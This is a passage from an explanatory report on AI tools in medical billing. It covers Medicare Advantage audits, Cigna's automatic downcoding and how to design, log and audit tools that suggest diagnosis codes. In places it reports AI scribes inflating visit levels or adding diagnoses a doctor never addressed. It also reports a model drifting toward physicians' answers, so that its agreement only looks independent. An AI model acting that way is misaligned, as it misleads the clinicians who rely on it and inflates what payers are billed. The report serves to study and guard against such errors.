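CMS also intends to use AI in the audits. Ferraina promised that the software would only support CMS's coders, and that certified human coders would make every decision that could lead to an overpayment finding. The inspector general's voluntary guidance contains no such requirement for the tools that propose diagnoses. CMS's coders could still be swayed by automation bias if they see the software's answer before they read the record.

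Some errors are visible without reading any medical records. The inspector general sampled 97 Medicare Advantage members who had a code for an acute stroke but no hospital record of one, and medical records did not support the diagnosis for any of them. Mintz's *OIG Focuses on Prevention in New Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Report* (2026) gives the estimated overpayment as $462 million for 2021. Some doctors may have picked the code for a new stroke for patients who had had one years before, an easy mistake in a search list. The inspector general chose a suspicious group, so the result doesn't describe stroke codes in general. A plan could run the same search on its own data, and after this audit it would have trouble explaining why it had not.

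### Insurers that lower the code themselves

The False Claims Act generally doesn't protect private insurers that pay with their own money, and reading the record behind every claim would cost them a great deal. Some have started to lower codes automatically. Under a Cigna policy that took effect on October 1, 2025, the insurer may pay for a level 4 or 5 office visit or consultation at one level lower. It makes this change without reading the patient's record, according to ACAAI, an association of allergists. A practice that disagrees can fax the record to Cigna and ask it to reconsider.

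Cigna has said that its downcoding policy does not apply to all physicians (Pierce, 2025, *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy*). It targets those who, in Cigna's view, consistently bill high levels for visits when the main diagnosis and other claim details don't suggest that level (Cantrell, 2025, *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*). Cigna can remove a physician from the program if a review finds that her codes follow the guidelines.

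The claim omits most of the information that determines the level. Suppose a doctor bills a visit for a cough at level 4 because she also dealt with the patient's diabetes. If she lists the cough first, Cigna's software may treat the visit as a level 4 claim for a cough. The claim also doesn't show how many minutes she spent or which test results she reviewed.

The American Medical Association (2025) asked Cigna to rescind the policy, arguing that it conflicts with the official guidelines for choosing a level. The American College of Rheumatology wrote to Cigna that many rheumatology visits really are level 4 or 5, because the patients have several illnesses and take drugs that need close monitoring. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine complained that Cigna had not disclosed the algorithms that trigger a reduction.

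Accounts differ on how widely the policy applies. The sleep physicians announced that Cigna had agreed to a pause, and Cantrell reports a pause in California, where the state medical association had questioned whether the policy was legal. But both ASP RCM Solutions, a billing company, and Dai and colleagues describe the policy as in force since October 2025. Any pause outside California was therefore probably short or partial. HCN's *A Real Insult*, a summary of a report on oncologists' objections, mentions similar policies at Aetna, Anthem and other insurers.

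When a doctor uses an AI scribe that proposes the visit level, Cigna's policy adds a second automated judgment. The scribe works from the conversation and Cigna's software works from the claim, and the software doesn't reliably correct the scribe's errors. If a scribe wrongly raises some of a doctor's visits to level 4, the software is unlikely to lower them as long as she bills about as many high levels as her peers. But a doctor who codes correctly and has sicker patients may lose a level on many visits. If most doctors adopt scribes and their levels rise together, the software will compare each doctor with an inflated norm.

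Appeals won't necessarily correct these errors either, because the evidence is the doctor's note. A doctor with a scribe can fax a long, well-organized draft, even if it lists problems she never dealt with. A doctor who did the work but wrote three lines may lose, which gives her a reason to buy a scribe. Many practices may not appeal, because the difference in payment for a single visit is small and someone has to find and fax the record for each appeal. A low number of appeals would therefore be poor evidence that Cigna had lowered the right codes.

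## Designing and checking tools that suggest codes

Audits and automatic downcoding begin only after a claim is submitted. Hospitals and software makers can act earlier by changing what a tool suggests and how it presents each suggestion, then measuring the errors that remain. Most of the relevant experiments concerned diagnosis or tasks outside medicine, so their results may not apply exactly to billing codes.

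### Choosing what to suggest

A tool can look for diagnoses to remove much as it looks for diagnoses to add. Auditors and reporters have already found some useful rules in Medicare Advantage data. Software could flag an acute stroke coded at an office visit with no hospital stay, or diabetic cataracts in a patient who has had both lenses replaced. It could also flag the 80-year-old man's pneumonia if the code reappears six months after he recovered.

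The software should ask the doctor whether to remove the diagnosis instead of deleting it automatically, because removal rules can be wrong too. A rule that flags untreated illnesses would wrongly flag the nerve damage in the man's feet if he takes nothing for it. Doctors may accept a wrong removal as readily as a wrong addition, so the software's maker has to test both kinds of suggestion.

Payment can influence which codes a tool suggests even if its maker leaves payment weights out of the software, because a model also learns from the codes that hospitals recorded in the past. If a hospital's staff asked about respiratory failure for ten years and never about hearing loss, a model trained on its records will probably find respiratory failure more reliably. To detect this, the maker would have to measure the share of true cases the tool finds, separately for diagnoses that raise payment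 and those that don't.

A tool that suggested every missing diagnosis would overwhelm doctors, so it needs to filter its suggestions. It can filter by clinical importance, as in the two randomized trials of problem-list prompts, or by whether the doctor dealt with the condition at this visit, which the billing rules generally require anyway. MiADE filters by note heading, which also has nothing to do with payment.

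### Showing the evidence in the chart

A tool that suggests diabetic kidney disease can display the kidney test that prompted the suggestion, so the physician doesn't have to search for it and an auditor can check it. Seeing the test doesn't always help physicians reject a wrong suggestion.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. A control group worked without AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or with a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. The ranked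 list brought no clear gain.

The explanation may not account for all of the benefit, because GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. It was right in 80 percent of cases that way, compared with 75 percent when it gave a single diagnosis and 65 percent for the first item on its list. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. It still did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's errors, so the explanation probably helped somewhat.

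Other experiments are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses presented, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that nearly all kinds of explanation change how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. It also describes dermatology experiments in which explanations increased automation bias among members of the public, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, adding explanations to a model's predictions did not significantly change how much clinicians relied on the model, but their confidence rose.

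A review of 57 studies, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's ability. Relevant explanations and signals of the AI's certainty helped with this. But three of the 11 also reported overreliance or a related bias, particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues suggests why the same display can both help and harm. Physicians who had answered wrongly switched to the AI's correct answer 77 percent of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34 percent if they did not. Apparent support also made physicians give up correct answers. The researchers did not vary the quality of the citations, so the difference may partly reflect how hard the questions were. They recommend that software indicate whether a source proves the answer or merely concerns the same subject.

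A coding tool should show the criteria for the diagnosis it suggests and which of them the chart meets. For example, a metformin prescription supports a diagnosis of diabetes but not of diabetic kidney disease. The tool should also show evidence against its suggestion, such as a normal repeat test. It should quote whole sentences, since a few highlighted words can lose their meaning. Beckh and colleagues found that human coders had marked "in the distant past" as the evidence for a history of smoking, though the phrase alone doesn't show that the patient smoked.

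A confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate. Suggestions marked 90 percent should be right about nine times in ten, and a hospital can check this on its own charts. The color-coded ratings that Qazi and colleagues tested improved physicians' diagnoses, but nobody has shown that such ratings work equally well for codes.

### Ordering the options and leaving them unticked

Ranked lists deserve particular caution. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw its ranked list gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of cases, depending on whether the accompanying reasons were correct. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis or a step-by-step explanation repeated GPT-4's error in 25 to 31 percent of cases. The ranking may not explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each format and the radiologists might have made some of the mistakes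 without its suggestions.

*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians could see an AI system's list of diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2 percent of visits and the top one in 60.9 percent. Like the Barcelona figures, these can't show how much being listed first affects which diagnosis clinicians choose.

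A hospital can measure how the order of options affects physicians' choices by randomizing it. Suppose a clarification query offers "acute respiratory failure with hypoxia" and "hypoxia without acute respiratory failure", and the software randomly puts each one first in half of the queries. If physicians choose respiratory failure 60 percent of the time when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second, listing it first raises its selection rate by ten percentage points. The software could randomize only when it rates the options about equally likely, so that an obvious answer would still appear at the top. Alphabetical order is not a neutral substitute, as the orders for abdominal CT scans showed.

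The evidence against preselecting a diagnosis comes from other kinds of decisions. *Systematic review of clinician-directed nudges in healthcare contexts* (Last, Buttenheim and colleagues) examined 39 studies published up to April 2020 and concluded that changing default options shows promise for improving clinicians' decisions. The review counted significant results instead of pooling the effects, and only a third of the studies had a minimal risk of bias. Still, the telemetry and platelet orders described earlier changed by more than 50 percentage points when a hospital altered a default. If a default can change orders that much, diagnoses should start unticked. Physicians would then have to click once for each diagnosis that belongs on the claim.

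### Letting the physician answer first

If the first figure a person sees acts as an anchor, physicians should do better if they commit to an answer before seeing the software's. The best evidence comes from tasks in which the advice was wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to judge whether defendants were guilty, with help from what they believed was an AI system. Its assessments were correct for the first two defendants but wrong for the third, whom participants judged less accurately if they saw the assessment before giving their own. The researchers cite an experiment on nutrition by Buçinca and colleagues with a similar result, although answering first did not remove the bias completely.

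When the AI is good, it matters less whether physicians form their own view before seeing its advice, or it is better for them to see the advice first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomized 70 American physicians to consult a customized version of GPT-4 either before or after forming their own view of difficult cases. Those who answered first scored 75 percent before seeing the AI's analysis and 82 percent after. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85 percent, which was not significantly different from 82, but they scored 8.9 points higher than the other group on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored close to 90 percent and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians who stayed closer to its answer usually gained.

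Having doctors answer before they see the tool's suggestion is most useful where the tool is often wrong or its errors are hard to notice. It suits the visit level and the choice between related diagnoses, because the doctor already has an opinion on these. It helps less with a forgotten diagnosis, since a doctor who has left out the nerve damage has no answer of her own to weigh against the suggestion. A doctor who uses a scribe could state her diagnoses and her estimate of the time aloud at the end of the visit, before she opens the draft.

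The tool must also form its own answer before it reads the physician's. Everett and colleagues instructed a model to analyze each case independently, but found signs that the physician's answers influenced it. A tool influenced this way would tend to confirm a physician's mistake, and its agreement would look like an independent second opinion.

### Keeping the note apart from the code

A second program that suggests codes can't catch a false sentence in a scribe's note if it reads only that note. It would also need to read sources the scribe didn't write, such as the test results, the orders or the recording, and flag diagnoses that only the note supports.

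Companies that make coding tools can directly measure how errors spread. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes a suitable method. The researchers wrote five clinical conversations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreting errors, had people act them out, and fed the recordings to two AI scribes. Two investigators then checked which errors had reached the notes. A coding company could extend the test by counting how many of the errors in the notes also produced a code.

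### Why a person's approval is weak evidence

A hospital can have a person approve every code and still have little idea whether anyone catches the mistakes. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, software used in Catalonia to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although only about 18 percent of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. Most of the officials' agreement may have been reasonable, because many prisoners are low-risk, but the low rate of disagreement doesn't show that they could recognize the software's mistakes.

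Comparing the error rate with the rejection rate can sometimes show that doctors are missing wrong codes. Suppose an audit finds that 100 of every 1,000 suggested codes are wrong, and doctors reject 32 of every 1,000. Even if every rejection is justified, doctors miss 68 wrong codes.

Physicians who review AI drafts also miss many errors. Biro and colleagues studied draft replies to patients' messages, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians in that research missed an average of two-thirds of the erroneous drafts. According to epocrates, participants submitted 35 to 45 percent of the erroneous drafts unedited, while 75 percent of participants considered the drafts safe.

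Human review can still help. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Those reviewers were correcting text, and garbled words are easier to notice than a plausible diagnosis that the patient doesn't have. The paper also warns that omissions are especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

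### Measuring a tool in use

A hospital can insert deliberately wrong suggestions to test whether its staff catch them. It should do this in a copy of the record system with fictional patients, since a false diagnosis in a live chart might stay there. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* argues for using this kind of isolated platform to test how AI handles patients' messages. Some participants should code the same cases without suggestions, as a baseline. People who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, so the test probably overestimates their usual vigilance.

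To measure a tool's effect on real codes, a hospital needs a group of clinicians who don't see its suggestions. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* reports a 13-week randomized trial with ten certified coders, in which AI suggestions reduced coding time without lowering accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025) had 15 health workers in Norway and Sweden each code 20 discharge summaries, half of them with a tool that suggested five to seven codes. On the longer texts, accuracy was 67 percent with the tool and 62 percent without it. On the shorter ones, it was 70 percent with the tool and 60 percent without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

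These trials show that a control group is feasible, but they are too small to detect modest changes in accuracy. Chomutare and colleagues also judged correctness mainly against one senior coder's codes. A large health system could run a larger trial at little extra cost by introducing a tool in randomly chosen clinics first.

Randomizing clinicians or clinics is safer than randomizing visits, because people can keep habits they learned from the software. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted patterns of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave some of them wrong advice about one type of pattern. In the next phase, people who had received that advice still got this type wrong 24 percent of the time, or 15 percent if they had been warned that the AI could make mistakes, compared with 6 percent for people who had never had help. If a hospital switched suggestions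 off for random visits, its doctors might still record what the tool had taught them to, and the comparison would understate the tool's effect.

The log should contain the doctor's first answer, the suggestion, the final code and the doctor's response time. Chomutare and colleagues recorded every suggestion and whether participants accepted, changed or ignored it. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of ear images, shows why the first answer matters. Across 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. But in 33 of those 46 cases the AI had agreed with the clinician's original answer, so at most 13 could have come from following a wrong suggestion.

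For visit levels, the log can also measure partial influence. Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard formula called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (suggested value − first estimate)

If a doctor first estimates 27 minutes, sees the software suggest 34 and settles on 30, she has moved 3/7 of the way to its figure, so the weight is about 0.43. A weight of 0 means she ignored the software, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. A hospital should worry mainly if the weight is as high for wrong figures as for right ones.

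The amount of editing is harder to interpret, because light editing could mean either good drafts or careless reading. In the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes, and the scribe's maker reported what percentage of the text they edited. The physicians also rated 356 of the notes for errors and possible harm. These ratings are more informative, although the physicians were checking drafts of their own visits.

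Logs of accepted and rejected suggestions are more useful once auditors have checked a sample of both. Suppose 90 percent of suggestions are right whether or not they raise payment, but doctors accept 70 percent of those that raise it and 50 percent of those that don't. Differences in accuracy can't explain that gap. Clinical importance might, since heart failure usually matters more than hearing loss, so the fairest comparison is between related codes, such as diabetes with and without complications. The hospital should also check which codes the tool suggests, because the tool can favor higher-weighted codes even if doctors treat all suggestions alike.

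### How many charts an audit needs

Suppose a hospital can tolerate a tool if 5 percent of the codes it adds are false, but not if 10 percent are. Reviewers check a random sample of the suggestions that doctors accepted, taking only one code from each chart because codes from the same note may share a mistake. The hospital decides in advance how many false codes will trigger an investigation, choosing a number that the sample would reach less than one time in 20 if 5 percent of the tool's codes were false.

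| Charts checked | False codes that trigger an investigation | Chance of triggering it if 5% are false | Chance of triggering it if 10% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 or more | 4% | 38% |
| 100 | 10 or more | 3% | 55% |
| 200 | 16 or more | 4% | 86% |

An audit of 50 charts would miss the bad tool more often than catch it, while an audit of 200 would catch it about six times in seven. The size of the hospital makes little difference, because 200 charts drawn at random from 5,000 are about as informative as 200 drawn from 500,000. Comparing two groups requires larger samples. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 5 percent in one group and 10 percent in the other, reviewers would need about 435 codes from each.

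The calculation assumes that the reviewers are always right. If they reject 5 percent of the correct codes, a tool with 5 percent false codes will appear to have nearly 10 percent. Two people should therefore separately review each chart in at least part of the sample, and the hospital should report how often they disagree.

Reviewers should not know which codes came from the tool, so the sample can include codes that clinicians entered without help, mixed in at random. In *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023) describe similar studies in which physicians rated outlines drawn by people and by software without knowing which was which. They caution that reviewers in such studies often lack information that the treating clinicians had, such as the physical examination. Auditors of codes therefore need the full record, and they also need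 a random sample of all visits to find missing codes.

Federal settlements provide a model for outside audits, though these audits measure errors in dollars rather than false codes. According to HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs*, some older agreements that companies signed when settling billing cases require an outside reviewer to check 50 paid claims, and a larger sample if the net error reaches 5 percent of the dollars paid. Newer agreements require a review of 100 claims and have no such threshold.

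In the 50-claim sample, underpayments can offset overpayments. If a tool adds a false diagnosis worth $3,000 to one stay and misses a real one worth the same amount on another, the net error is zero. Anyone auditing a suggestion tool should therefore count the two errors separately. When a larger sample is necessary, these agreements also require the reviewer to trace overpaid claims back through the systems that produced them, a requirement that would transfer well to AI. If regulators or insurers required hospitals to keep the tool's logs, a reviewer could trace a false code to the suggestion that started it. Insurers could also ask for these audits before they lower any codes automatically.

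### Whether the checks bring the paperwork back

Hospitals buy these tools largely to save time, but checking the suggested codes could use up the time saved. At the five academic centers, scribes saved clinicians 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patients. If a doctor needed a minute to verify each suggested code, verifying 16 codes in those eight hours would cancel the saving. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient-portal conversations found that AI-drafted replies may add editing work in some cases, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

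The time saved depends on the length of the text. In the Scandinavian trial, the tool cut the median coding time for long texts by 123 seconds, or 46 percent, so a coder could spend a minute checking and still finish sooner. On short texts it saved 11 seconds, which was not statistically significant and would leave no time for a check.

Many of the measures take no time from clinicians, though. The software maker can choose suggestions without regard to payment, randomize the order of equal options and log the answers, and a few reviewers can do the audits. Suppose a tool makes 100,000 suggestions a year. An extra 30 seconds on each would take clinicians about 830 hours, while four audits of 200 charts each, at 20 minutes a chart, would take reviewers about 270 hours.

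Answering first takes clinicians' time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first spent 57 seconds longer on each case, though the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds. The cases were difficult to diagnose, and a doctor who only has to name the diagnoses she would have entered anyway should need less extra time.

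A hospital could reserve the slower checks for suggestions that would change a patient's treatment or move a stay into a higher payment group. Payment should not influence what the tool suggests, but it is a sensible guide to which codes to check. If the audits find few false codes, the hospital can relax the checks. If a tool saves time only when nobody reads its suggestions, the hospital should weigh the cost of the resulting errors, including repayments, against the time saved.
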